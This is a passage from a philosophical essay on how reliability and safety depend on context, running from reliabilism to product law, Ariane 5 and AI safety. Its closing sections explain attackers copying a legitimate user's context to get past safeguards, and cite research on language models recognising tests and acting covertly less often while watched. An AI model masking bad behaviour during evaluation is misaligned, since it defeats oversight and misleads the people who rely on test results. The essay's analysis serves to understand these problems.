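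Juan Comesaña (2002) answers that "reliable" is incomplete until a world is specified, much as "poisonous" is incomplete until we say to whom. When you call the twin's beliefs justified, you may mean that the process behind them is reliable in the actual world, which is true, or that it is reliable in her world, which is false. People who disagree about her may have different worlds in mind. Goldman objected that ordinary people don't evaluate beliefs relative to different circumstances in this way. The proposal also works less well when the twin describes her own beliefs. If she says "my beliefs are justified", her claim is false on both readings, because the actual world, for her, is the demon's world.

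Peter Graham relies on normal conditions instead, which he defines using Millikan's theory of functions. On his account, perception has the function of giving accurate information, and its normal conditions are those in which it acquired that function. These don't include demons, so the twin's eyesight can be reliable even though it fails in the demon's world. Jarrett Leplin's version is stricter and requires that a reliable process would never produce a false belief in normal conditions. That seems too strict for eyesight, unless conditions count as abnormal whenever someone mistakes a stranger for a friend.

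Graham's view avoids the problem about the twin's own claim, because the history of her eyesight is the same whoever is speaking. But it depends on her having such a history. If the demon created her from nothing, with no ancestors, her perception would have no function and so no normal conditions, although her experiences and reasoning could be the same as in the original case.

### Which process?

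Even if everyone agreed on the world and the district, they might disagree about which process to assess. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) describes a woman called Smith who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple near the house. Her belief is clearly justified. But the events in her eyes and brain happened only once, so they have no success rate. Only a repeatable type of process has one, and the same events belong to countless types.

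| Type of process | Reliability in general |
|---|---|
| Forming a belief by sight | Fairly high |
| Judging that a maple is near from the characteristic look of maple leaves | Much higher |
| Identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction | Low |

The last description fits because a window pane is solid, though Smith can see through it. Until reliabilists identify the relevant type, their theory has no implications about whether her belief is justified. Conee and Feldman call this the generality problem. They require a solution to choose types by a principle rather than case by case, to give plausible verdicts, and to preserve the idea that reliability is what justifies a belief. A theory that recognised only the types "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence" might give good verdicts, but the quality of the evidence, rather than reliability,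 would be what justifies the belief.

Everyday types are too broad. A quick glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about how many leaves it has. Very narrow types have the opposite fault. Suppose Smith recognises an elm by the tiny notches around the edge of a leaf. Jones counts the same notches, divides by six and gets nine, which he has arbitrarily decided is the magic number for elms. If only elms have that exact pattern of notches, a type that covers just this pattern and the resulting belief is perfectly reliable for both of them. At the extreme, as Goldman himself had noted, a type with only one instance is either completely reliable or completely unreliable, depending on whether that one belief is true.

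The generality problem is different from the question "reliable where?", though the two are easy to confuse because both concern how to calculate a success rate. Let r(T, E) be the share of true beliefs among those that a process of type T produces in environment E. The generality problem is about T, while the barn and demon cases are about E. If we decide that the driver's type is "recognising a barn from the road in good light", his success rate is still 5% in the district and nearly 100% in the country as a whole. If we instead fix the environment, say as the view from Smith's window this summer, sight in general and guessing the number of leaves still have different success rates.

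Conee and Feldman treat choosing which type of process to assess and choosing the environments to assess it in as separate tasks. For the environments, they borrow William Alston's answer, which counts a process as reliable if it would yield mostly truths over a wide range of situations that we typically encounter. That answer leaves open which type of process to assess.

One can move conditions from E into T. PhilPapers' *the generality problem for reliabilism* gives the series "visual perception", "visual perception under favorable conditions" and "visual perception under favorable conditions at this very place and time". But someone still has to choose which conditions to move, and moving all of them leaves a type with a single instance.

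One family of replies relies on how people ordinarily describe belief formation. If asked how Smith formed her belief, most people would say that she saw the tree, without mentioning the window or the day of the week. Erik Olsson connects this with Eleanor Rosch's research on names in the 1970s. People shown a Labrador tend to call it a dog, not an animal or a Labrador, and in one of her studies at least 530 of 540 answers used the same middle-level word for an object. Martin Jönsson (2013) showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and found that viewers largely agreed on the verb for how each character did it. The viewers' estimates of how reliable these processes were also correlated with their judgements of whether the beliefs were justified. Jönsson's study is the most direct evidence that people can select a type of process without a philosopher's help, but it doesn't explain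 how a glance can justify one belief and not another, since "she saw it" describes both.

Jack Lyons (2019) has a more precise proposal, based on psychology. He identifies the relevant type with the complete procedure the mind used to process the information and the values of any psychological variables that affect the processing in a lawlike way. Lighting and the distribution of attention are relevant, but the colour of Smith's socks is not. Smith and Jones process the notches differently, so their methods belong to different types. Whether Jones's method counts as unreliable depends on how wide a range of leaves we test it on.

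Lyons's proposal also shows why choosing a process type doesn't settle which environment to assess its reliability in. The façades down the road don't affect how the driver's mind processes what he sees, so his process is of the same type in the district as in the rest of the country, and only the proportion of real barns differs.

Other reliabilists reply that the problem isn't theirs alone. Comesaña argued in 2006 that every theory of justified belief has to explain what it is for a belief to be *based* on something, and that any such explanation would either face the generality problem or solve it. Matheson's *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* (2015) answers that Comesaña's own solution fails and that theories based on evidence face no parallel problem. Goldman later pointed out that people judge reliability all the time without being able to specify a type.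 In his example, Henry watches his friend Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots and concludes that her technique is fairly reliable, though he couldn't describe it. Goldman seems right about that, but Henry has watched her only at her local gym, and his conclusion might not hold outdoors in a wind.

### Seat, shape and situation

Ernest Sosa, who thinks of knowledge as a kind of successful performance, separates three things that Geraldine's success depends on. He defines a competence as a disposition to succeed reliably enough when one tries. According to a review of his book *Epistemology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a complete competence consists of a seat, a shape and a situation. The seat is the underlying skill in a person's brain, nerves and body. The shape is her present state, such as being awake, sober and alert. The situation is her surroundings, such as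 the light and, for a driver, the road surface.

Consider a skilled archer at a target range.

| The archer is | Seat | Shape | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober and alert, at noon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asleep on the grass, at noon | Yes | No | Yes |
| Drunk, at noon | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sober and alert, in the dark | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drunk, in the dark | Yes | No | No |

"She is a good archer" is true in every row because it describes the seat, while "As things stand, we can count on her to hit the target" is true only in the first row. Someone who calls her "reliable" could mean either, and a captain choosing tonight's team needs to know which.

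The division between shape and situation is finer than the one between general and specific ability. A drunk archer at noon and a sober one in the dark both lack the specific ability to hit the target, the first because of shape and the second because of situation. Gómez Alonso (2021), in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences*, explains shape as the agent's overall intrinsic state and situation as the external circumstances. A perfect duplicate of the drunk archer would also be drunk, but a perfect duplicate of the sober one might be standing in daylight.

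Sleep and drunkenness are both part of an archer's shape, but they affect the conditional "she would hit the target if she tried" differently. A drunk archer can try, and she would probably miss. A sleeping archer can't shoot without waking up, so the most obvious way to imagine her trying is to imagine her awake, and then she would probably hit. The conditional is therefore true of her even though she is in no shape to shoot. To test her present shape, we have to hold her sleep fixed, much as Lewis held fixed the structure of the sorcerer's glass.

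In *the virtue epistemologist*, an interview with Marshall, Sosa imagines the huntress Diana taking a long shot in the dark while drunk. He allows that the shot might hit its target through sublime skill and still be worse for being so badly chosen. Yet drink and darkness mean that she lacks the right shape and situation, so it isn't obvious why the hit would be due to competence and not to luck. Perhaps her skill is great enough that they only lower her success rate. In that case, the "yes" and "no" in the table stand for ranges on a scale, and someone has to decide how much light is enough.

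Sosa holds that a community decides which conditions count, through what it cares about. Nobody judges a driver's competence by how he would drive drunk or underwater, because nobody values good driving in those conditions. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* reports that he says the same of eyesight, which we judge by how well people see when sober, alert and in good light. A people who hunted at night might set a different standard for both archery and eyesight. Even if their archers had the same response profiles as ours, the two peoples would then disagree about who was competent.

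Success under the chosen conditions isn't always enough for competence. Lance Armstrong's drug use made him more likely to win cycling races, but Sosa denies that his drug-induced disposition to win was a competence. So Sosa uses "proper shape" to exclude ways of succeeding that people disapprove of, as well as states in which an agent fails.

Sosa also distinguishes conditions that a performer must pay attention to from those she may take for granted. A basketball player has to judge her distance from the basket, but she needn't check the power supply. If the lights nearly fail but stay on, her shot is no worse. In 2021 Sosa applied this distinction to the barn façades, and he now holds that the driver knows he is looking at a barn, even though he could easily have been wrong. The driver is alert, the light is good and there is a real barn in front of him, so the conditions for his competence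 are in place, even if they nearly weren't. The usual verdict is that the driver doesn't know, and those who accept it can say that he was not entitled to take the absence of façades for granted in a district full of them.

### Scores and the people who take the test

In testing theory, reliability is the consistency of scores. If each person's score is a true score plus random error, the reliability of the scores is

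variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of error)

which has the same form as the expected stability of the children's profiles at the summer camp. Consistent scores can still be wrong. Bathroom scales that always read three kilograms too heavy are reliable in this sense, but reading them is a poor way to form true beliefs about one's weight.

The formula contains the variance of the test-takers' true scores, so reliability depends on who takes the test. Suppose the error on an exam has a standard deviation of 5 points. In a whole year group whose true scores have a standard deviation of 15, the reliability is 225/(225 + 25), or .90. If a university gives the same exam to students admitted from a narrow band near the top, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 5, the reliability is 25/(25 + 25), or .50. Each student's score is as precise as before, but the differences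 between students are now no larger than the errors, so the exam is much worse at ranking them.

Testing theorists attribute reliability to the scores of a particular population, not to the test itself. A publisher who advertises an exam as having "reliability .90" has left out whose scores produced the figure.

### One diagnostic test in two populations

Whether to believe a medical test result depends on the conditions in the same way. Suppose a test has a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning it is positive for 90% of people who have the disease, and a *specificity* of 95%, meaning it is negative for 95% of people who don't. If 10,000 people take it in a screening programme and 1% of them have the disease, 90 of the 100 who are ill will test positive, as will 495 of the 9,900 who are well. A positive result is therefore right in 90 of 585 cases, or about 15%.

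At a specialist clinic, 30% of patients have the disease. Of 10,000 patients, 3,000 are ill and 7,000 are well. The test is positive for 2,700 of the ill and 350 of the well, so a positive result is right in 2,700 of 3,050 cases, or about 89%.

If p is the share of people who have the disease, a positive result is more likely right than wrong when

0.90p > 0.05(1 − p)

which holds when p is above about 5.3%.

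A doctor who believes the results is using a process in Goldman's sense, and its success rate depends on the type of process and the environment.

| Type of process | Screening (1% ill) | Clinic (30% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Believing any result | 95.0% | 93.5% |
| Believing a positive result | 15.4% | 88.5% |
| Believing a negative result | 99.9% | 95.7% |

Each row fixes a type and leaves the environment open, and each column fixes an environment and leaves the type open. If a doctor in the screening programme tells a patient with a positive result that the test is "95% accurate", she is giving the figure in the top row, but the patient needs the one below it. Saying the same thing at the clinic would mislead patients much less, although the test and the way she uses it would be the same.

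These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, but they can differ too. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein argued in 1978 that many diagnostic tests had disappointed doctors because researchers first tried them on too narrow a range of patients. One of their examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance associated with bowel cancer. A test can look excellent when a study compares people who have advanced disease with healthy people, but it may do worse with early disease, or with people whose other illnesses produce similar signs.

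Suppose the imaginary test detects 96% of advanced cases and 66% of early ones. If 80% of the ill people in the original study had advanced disease, the test's sensitivity there was 90%. In a screening programme where only 20% of ill people have advanced disease, its sensitivity is 72%, so it misses 28 of every 100 ill people instead of 10.

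## Safety and the conditions it is relative to

A blood test that misses 28 of every 100 ill people isn't very reliable, though drawing the blood may hurt nobody. Whether the test is safe depends partly on whether the harm from a missed diagnosis counts against it. Calling a product safe leaves even more unstated than calling it reliable. It doesn't specify who might get hurt, how badly, how likely that is, or what they would be doing with the product.

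### Safety in product law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), better known as the General Product Safety Regulation, fills some of these gaps. It defines a product as safe if, "under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use", it presents no risk, or only the minimum risks compatible with its use, provided those risks are acceptable and consistent with a high level of consumer protection. A kitchen knife can meet this standard because a blade that cuts bread can also cut a finger, so some risk is unavoidable. Any product that doesn't meet the standard is legally dangerous, but a product isn't dangerous just because a safer one is on sale.

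Foreseeable use includes much more than typical use. Few people bite into soap, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) warn about soap that looks like a cupcake, because small pieces could come off in someone's mouth. The maker can't defend such soap by saying it is meant for washing. The guidelines also mention detergent decorated with cartoon characters, which may attract children.

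When a product needs cybersecurity features, an assessment of its safety also has to consider deliberate interference by "malicious third parties". The manufacturer of an internet-connected heater can foresee hackers, so the heater has to be safe even when hackers might attack it. This is true even though a philosopher might compare a hacker who makes the heater overheat to the sorcerer who protects his glass, since both interfere from outside.

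*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) defines the "intended purpose" of an AI system as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions stated in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A provider can narrow the intended purpose by writing stricter instructions, but these narrow the foreseeable misuse only if people are likely to follow them.

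An average over all users can hide a foreseeable danger. Suppose a cleaning product injures adults once in a million uses and toddlers once in a thousand, and toddlers account for one use in a thousand. The overall rate is about two injuries per million uses, which looks low, but the risk per use is a thousand times greater for a toddler than for an adult. The regulation requires assessors to consider children, older people and people with disabilities in particular, which makes such a danger harder to overlook.

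### The operational design domain

Engineers who build automated vehicles state the conditions in more detail. A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to drive. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) mentions road layout, speed limits and weather as examples.

A domain can be very narrow, such as "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph" for an emergency braking system. Narrowing the domain makes strong evidence easier to get, because there are fewer kinds of situation to test. But the claim then covers only that domain, and the system may do harm outside it. For example, if the system brakes hard when there is no obstacle, the car behind may run into the braking car.

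With D for the domain and r for the highest acceptable risk, the claim is:

risk(x, c) ≤ r for every condition c in D

A claim that a system is safe in conditions D doesn't cover conditions outside D. If a car designed for dry roads drives into a snowstorm and crashes, the crash doesn't contradict the claim. So engineers need a further claim about what happens when the car leaves its domain. The outline safety argument that McDermid and his co-authors present includes this as a separate goal. The car might have to notice the snow and pull over, and it must be able to do both in snow.

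A short description of a domain can also include conditions that nobody has tested. Suppose engineers test a car on German motorways and describe its domain as "motorways in daylight". That description also covers French motorways. McDermid and colleagues ask whether moving from Germany to France would make the car choose unsafe paths. To find out, engineers would have to check whether the two countries use different road signs, whether signs that look the same mean the same, and whether they are the same size, since a smaller sign is harder to detect from a distance.

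SAE International, an engineering body whose levels of driving automation are an industry standard, reserves its highest level for vehicles with no limits on where and when they can drive. A vehicle can still qualify for this level if it can't complete trips that no human driver could manage, such as one through a white-out snowstorm or along a flooded road. "Drive anywhere" therefore means drive wherever a competent person could.

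### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to software that had worked well on the previous rocket, Ariane 4. The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's position and movement. Events followed in this order:

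1. A function that aligned the system before launch kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. Ariane 4 had a use for this arrangement, but Ariane 5 did not.
2. The function calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number grew much larger than the designers had expected.
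3. The software tried to convert the number into a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. The number was too large, and the conversion caused an error.
4. The unit responded to the error as its specification required, by shutting down. The backup unit ran the same software and had just shut down for the same reason.
5. The main computer read the failed unit's error data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened. The rocket turned so sharply that it broke up.

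The engineers had relied on a bare claim and not on the conditional claim that was true:

- Bare claim: the inertial reference software works.
- Conditional claim: the software works on flights where the horizontal bias stays below the limit during those 40 seconds.

The difference between conditional and unconditional safety never mattered on Ariane 4, because every flight met the condition under which the software was safe. Ariane 5's software was the same in the relevant respects, so a copy of software that had guided one rocket correctly could destroy another.

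The programmers were partly aware of the condition. They had protected some of the software's conversions against numbers that were too large, but left this one unprotected, partly to save computing time, because they believed the value was physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this belief. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification, so testing a unit against that specification would not have revealed the problem. A realistic simulation of the whole flight could have revealed it.

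The backup unit also depended on an unstated condition, that the two units would fail independently. If each unit fails on one flight in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both will fail on one flight in a million. But if the cause is a number that both units calculate in the same way, the backup adds almost no protection. Shutting down a unit that reports an error is sensible when the likely cause is a random hardware fault, because the other unit is probably working, but it was the wrong response to a fault in software that both units shared.

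The board criticised the view that software should be considered correct until shown to be at fault. It recommended assuming software is faulty until accepted methods demonstrate that it is correct. Engineers would still have to state which flights the demonstration applies to, or the same mistake could happen again on the next rocket.

### Reliable parts in an unsafe whole

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, writes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that "safety is a system property, not a component property." She argues that a system can cause harm even when every part meets its specification. She gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. The probable explanation is that its legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, as engineers knew such legs could, and that the software treated this signal as a landing and switched off the engines while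 the craft was still well above the ground. More reliable legs or a more reliable computer would not have helped, because neither broke.

Safety doesn't require reliable parts. If a railway signal turns red whenever its wiring fails, unreliable wiring may delay trains every week without putting anyone in danger.

The safety of a part can therefore change when its surroundings do, just as a harbour town becomes more vulnerable when a friendly fleet sails away. Widening the system to include the surroundings makes safety more nearly intrinsic, because a duplicate of the town and fleet together would be equally well defended. But it is hard to know how much of the surroundings to include. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) counts other software, equipment, the physical environment, users and even social conditions as part of an AI system's context. A hospital that uses a diagnostic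 program to make up for a shortage of staff may get worse results from it than one where doctors have time to question its advice.

Under Leveson's principle, engineers can still say something about a part in advance. A standard for cars allows them to analyse a "safety element out of context", as long as they state what they assume about its use. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult with a flat electric motor. A car might have a motor at each wheel, a single motor on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or only rear motors. Analysing every possible arrangement was harder than analysing one actual car. The analysis can still support a conditional claim about the motor, but someone has to check whether a particular car meets the conditions.

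### Is safety a property of an AI model?

The Commission's guidelines count chatbots as products, so their makers also have to consider foreseeable use. This is hard because the same language model, the trained program that produces the text, can draft letters, tutor children and write software. An application built on the model may add instructions, filters and access to other software.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that one can't even ask most questions about AI safety without first specifying a context. They are mainly concerned with misuse, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

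1. Whether a piece of text does harm often depends on what someone does with it.
2. The model doesn't see what the person will do with it, and a person with bad intentions can hide this.
3. So the model can prevent the harmful uses only by refusing the harmless ones too.
4. Refusing all of them would make the model useless for much ordinary work.
5. So the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model.

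Their best example is phishing, in which criminals send e-mails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. A phishing e-mail may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline at work. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model could avoid writing such messages only by refusing to write e-mails, whereas e-mail scanners can check the link.

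The claim that the model can't see the context is less convincing when one system does more of the work. A system that finds the victims, writes the messages and builds the false web page has far more evidence of what is going on. An attacker could still divide the work among several conversations so that each looks innocent. So the claim is strongest for short, general-purpose tasks and weaker for long ones that reveal their purpose.

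Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model should refuse to produce it in every context. They also think that a blanket refusal can be worthwhile when it puts little burden on legitimate users, and that their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias than to misuse. They conclude that safety has to include much more than training models to refuse requests, not that such training is useless.

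Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This is a good objection to the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, but a weaker one to their argument, which already allows for some interventions in the model. It is also more about where people should intervene than about what kind of property safety is. A locksmith can make a key open a door by filing the key, even though whether it opens the door also depends on the lock. The remaining dispute is over how often a request contains enough evidence of its purpose for changes to the model to help.

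McDermid and colleagues call the two approaches "downstream" and "upstream". Downstream safety work assesses a system where people will use it. In a care home, a humanoid robot may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk from the same robot may be maintenance workers, who need to be able to turn off its autonomy before approaching it. Upstream work assesses what a general-purpose model can do before anyone has chosen an application, such as whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

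Upstream work still relies on conditions. The paper lists four kinds of argument developers might give for a model's safety, and each depends on different things.

| Argument | What it claims | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting | A realistic setting that nobody tested |
| Control | Safeguards prevent such outcomes | Someone removing the safeguards |
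| Trustworthiness | The model could cause such outcomes but robustly behaves as intended | A condition that changes its behaviour |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges that the model poses no catastrophic risk | The adviser sharing the model's faults |

The control argument can hold even if the model has a dangerous disposition that its safeguards mask, as packing masks a vase's fragility. A thief who copied such a model without its safeguards would get something dangerous. The inability argument is that the model lacks the dangerous capacity, so it would still apply to a stolen copy unless the thief trained the copy further.

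Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, tie safety more strongly to downstream use. They argue that a general-purpose model can't produce harm on its own, and that even dangerous knowledge does harm only if somebody has the motive and resources to use it. Their approach builds on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after a serious fire at the Windscale reactor.

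Arsenic is poisonous even in a sealed jar, where it can't harm anyone. Saying that a model has a dangerous capability can be like saying that arsenic is poisonous, while saying that an application is safe is more like saying that the jar is safe on a particular shelf. Someone can establish the capability by finding one realistic setting in which the model does the dangerous thing, but to establish that the model is safe in every realistic setting, they would have to rule out that behavior in all of them.

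### When an attacker can copy a harmless context

One remedy is to give the model more context, for example by asking users why they want the information. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that safeguards usually infer this context from what users write, and users can easily make it up. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) turns this observation into a mathematical argument.

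Suppose a security consultant and an intruder both want an analysis of the same weakness in a piece of software. Only the consultant has permission to test it, but the intruder can send the same request, claim the same purpose and give the same answers to any further questions. A safeguard then receives the same evidence in both cases, so it must give both people the same answer or, if it chooses at random, the same chances of each answer.

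Let B(a) be the value of answer a to the legitimate user and M(a) its value to the attacker, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If legitimate users must receive an average value of at least q, the least help that the attacker can receive is

Γ(q) = the lowest average M(a), over all ways of choosing answers for which the average B(a) is at least q

Some invented values show how this works.

| Answer | Value to the consultant | Value to the intruder |
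|---|---|---|
| A refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Advice on protective measures | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| An explanation of the weakness | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| A complete working attack | 1.0 | 0.95 |

If consultants must receive an average value of 0.7, the intruder gets at least 0.3. Choosing between the advice and the explanation with equal probability lowers the consultant's average to 0.55 and the intruder's to 0.2. Asking more questions doesn't help as long as the intruder can copy the consultant's answers. A new kind of answer might help if it were as useful to consultants as the explanation is and less useful to intruders.

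The argument depends on the assumption that every answer with value to legitimate users also has some value to an attacker. If the set of possible answers is finite, the ratio of an answer's value to an attacker to its value to a legitimate user has a minimum, ρ, and Γ(q) is at least ρq. In the table, ρ is 0.25, the ratio for the advice on protective measures. Because ρ is positive, no safeguard can give legitimate users something useful while giving nothing useful to an attacker who successfully imitates them. The paper concludes that a system can't combine useful capability, reliable safety and open access, meaning access without a trusted credential.

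The response profile gives another way to state this problem. Let v(c) be the part of condition c that a system can detect. If v(c₁) = v(c₂), the system can't adjust its behaviour to the difference between c₁ and c₂, so it can't meet the requirements of safety in both conditions if they call for different behaviour. People face this problem too. For example, a locksmith who teaches an evening class may be training a burglar even if he questions his students carefully.

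The result is less sweeping than the paper's title suggests. It concerns the worst case, in which the attacker imitates a legitimate user perfectly, but many real attackers are careless. It shows that the help an attacker gets can't be zero, but ρ could be too small to worry about. It also measures how useful an answer would be to an attacker, not how much harm follows. An explanation of a software weakness is of little use to an intruder if the software's owner fixes the weakness first.

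A credential that attackers can't copy would change the evidence. Wybitul suggests checks on a user's identity or institution. These would let a safeguard give a verified consultant the explanation and everyone else only the advice. They wouldn't guarantee safety, because a verified consultant might break into a system he has no permission to test. The 2026 paper therefore requires evidence tied to what people do with the answer, which is much harder to provide in advance than proof of who they are.

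### Could anything be safe in every context?

"Safe in every context" makes sense even if safety is always relative to a context, because it covers all contexts, just as "unbreakable" covers every fall. The phrase still needs a standard of acceptable risk. Under the EU definition, a product's risks must be compatible with its use. A knife has a fairly clear use, but a general-purpose model has thousands, and a risk that is reasonable in a tool for security consultants may be unreasonable in a homework tutor.

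The absence of an official standard doesn't by itself make a thing less safe. In a comment on the essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a reader imagines a metal rod that meets a safety standard for cars, and the same rod in a world where nobody has written that standard. The reader says a car with the rod would be equally safe in both worlds, though using the rod would be less wise without a standard to check it against. This seems right, because a written standard gives people a reason to trust the rod without making the metal any stronger.

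"Every context" also has to exclude contexts that turn the thing into something else. A rubber ball isn't fragile just because it would shatter after being cooled in liquid nitrogen. Similarly, a model that becomes dangerous after someone retrains it may not have been dangerous before. But if anyone can download the model and retrain it cheaply, an assessment of its release should include retraining, because retraining is foreseeable.

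With these points settled, the claim makes sense, but hardly any useful system could satisfy it. A program that refuses every request could be safe if only the harm done by its answers counts, but not if failing to help also counts as harm. For example, a nurse and a poisoner might send it the same question about which two medicines are dangerous together. Refusing could harm the nurse's patient, and answering could help the poisoner. No response is safe in both contexts, though most developers could reasonably decide that answering does more good than harm.

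### Measuring how far behaviour depends on context

Model scores often come from a system chosen to do well. According to *AI as systems not just models*, the capability score that a developer reports for a model is roughly the best that any system built on it achieves:

reported score of model m ≈ the highest score of any system s built on m

Researchers looking for dangerous behaviour also search for extremes by trying to find a system in which the model behaves badly. Both searches are useful, but neither shows how a model usually behaves. A more thorough search might also find a more extreme result.

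A different approach is to vary the context and measure how much of the behaviour changes with it. EigenBench (2025) compares the values that language models express by having models judge one another's responses to a range of scenarios against a written set of values, then combining the judgements into scores. The paper also assigned the models different personas to test whether the scores reflected the models or their instructions. The persona explained 79% of the variance in the scores and the model explained 21%.

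These percentages depend on which personas and models the researchers compared, as Lewontin said of genes and environments. Suppose the contributions of persona and model add up, and someone repeats the study with personas that differ half as much. Halving the spread divides the variance by four, so the persona's contribution falls from 79 units to about 20 while the model's remains 21. The persona then explains about 48% of the variance, although the models are the same.

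The 79% also partly reflects the models themselves, because how a model responds to a persona is part of its own response profile, just as a child's response to teasing was part of his. A model that took on every persona equally well would have a stable and perhaps worrying trait, but in this analysis that trait would appear as variance due to the persona. The scores also come from models judging written responses, so they don't directly measure how much harm a model would do in use. But they are evidence against assuming that a score obtained under one set of instructions will hold under another.

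### When the test changes the behaviour

A test is also a context, and some systems behave differently when they are being tested. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The test results accurately measured the cars' emissions in the laboratory but were very misleading about their emissions in traffic.

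Language models can also often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort records of conversations and tasks into tests and real use. The best model did much better than chance, though not as well as people given the same task. Recognising a test when asked to look for one doesn't show that a model behaves differently during it. But in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that models acted covertly less often the more aware they were of being tested. Training models not to act covertly appeared to work, but the researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so the size of either effect may have changed.

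A simple calculation shows how misleading a test can become. Suppose a model behaves badly in a share g of the cases that it treats as real, and never in those that it treats as tests. If it recognises a share s of tests and mistakes a share f of ordinary cases for tests, then

rate of bad behaviour in tests = (1 − s)g

rate of bad behaviour in ordinary use = (1 − f)g

Suppose a model behaves badly 10% of the time when it thinks it is in ordinary use, and never when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 5% of ordinary use for a test, it will behave badly in 2% of tests but 9.5% of ordinary use. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 2% more precisely. A tester who knew the 80% and 5% rates could correct the figure, but both are hard to measure because a model may recognise a test without showing it.

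Whether this is a case of a fink, a mask or a mimic depends on which disposition one asks about. If the model is disposed to behave badly in ordinary use, recognising the test masks that disposition. If one asks whether the model is safe, its good behaviour in the test is a mimic, because it looks like a safe model's behaviour but has a different cause. It would be a fink if the test made the model really safe while the test lasted. The Volkswagen cars are closer to a fink, because the software changed how the engine was running, and the car really was cleaner until the test ended. A test normally leaves a language model's trained parameters unchanged, so "mask" and "mimic" fit better. Someone who counts the model's temporary internal state as part of what it is like could still call this case a fink.

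The mask comes from inside the model, like the self-control of the man who never shows his temper. His self-control works wherever people provoke him, which is a reason to count it as part of his character. But recognising a test restrains the model only where somebody is checking, so people outside the test have no such reason to trust the model.

Testers can try to make tests look more like ordinary use. Like the intruder who imitates a consultant, they need a copy that the system can't tell from the original. If they succeed, (1 − s) and (1 − f) become equal and the test gives the right rate for the cases it covers. But small details can reveal a test, such as an invented company with no history or a suspiciously tidy task. Developers can also monitor ordinary use, which doesn't require a convincing copy, though they may then discover a dangerous condition only after it has occurred in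 use, as the engineers of Ariane 5 did.
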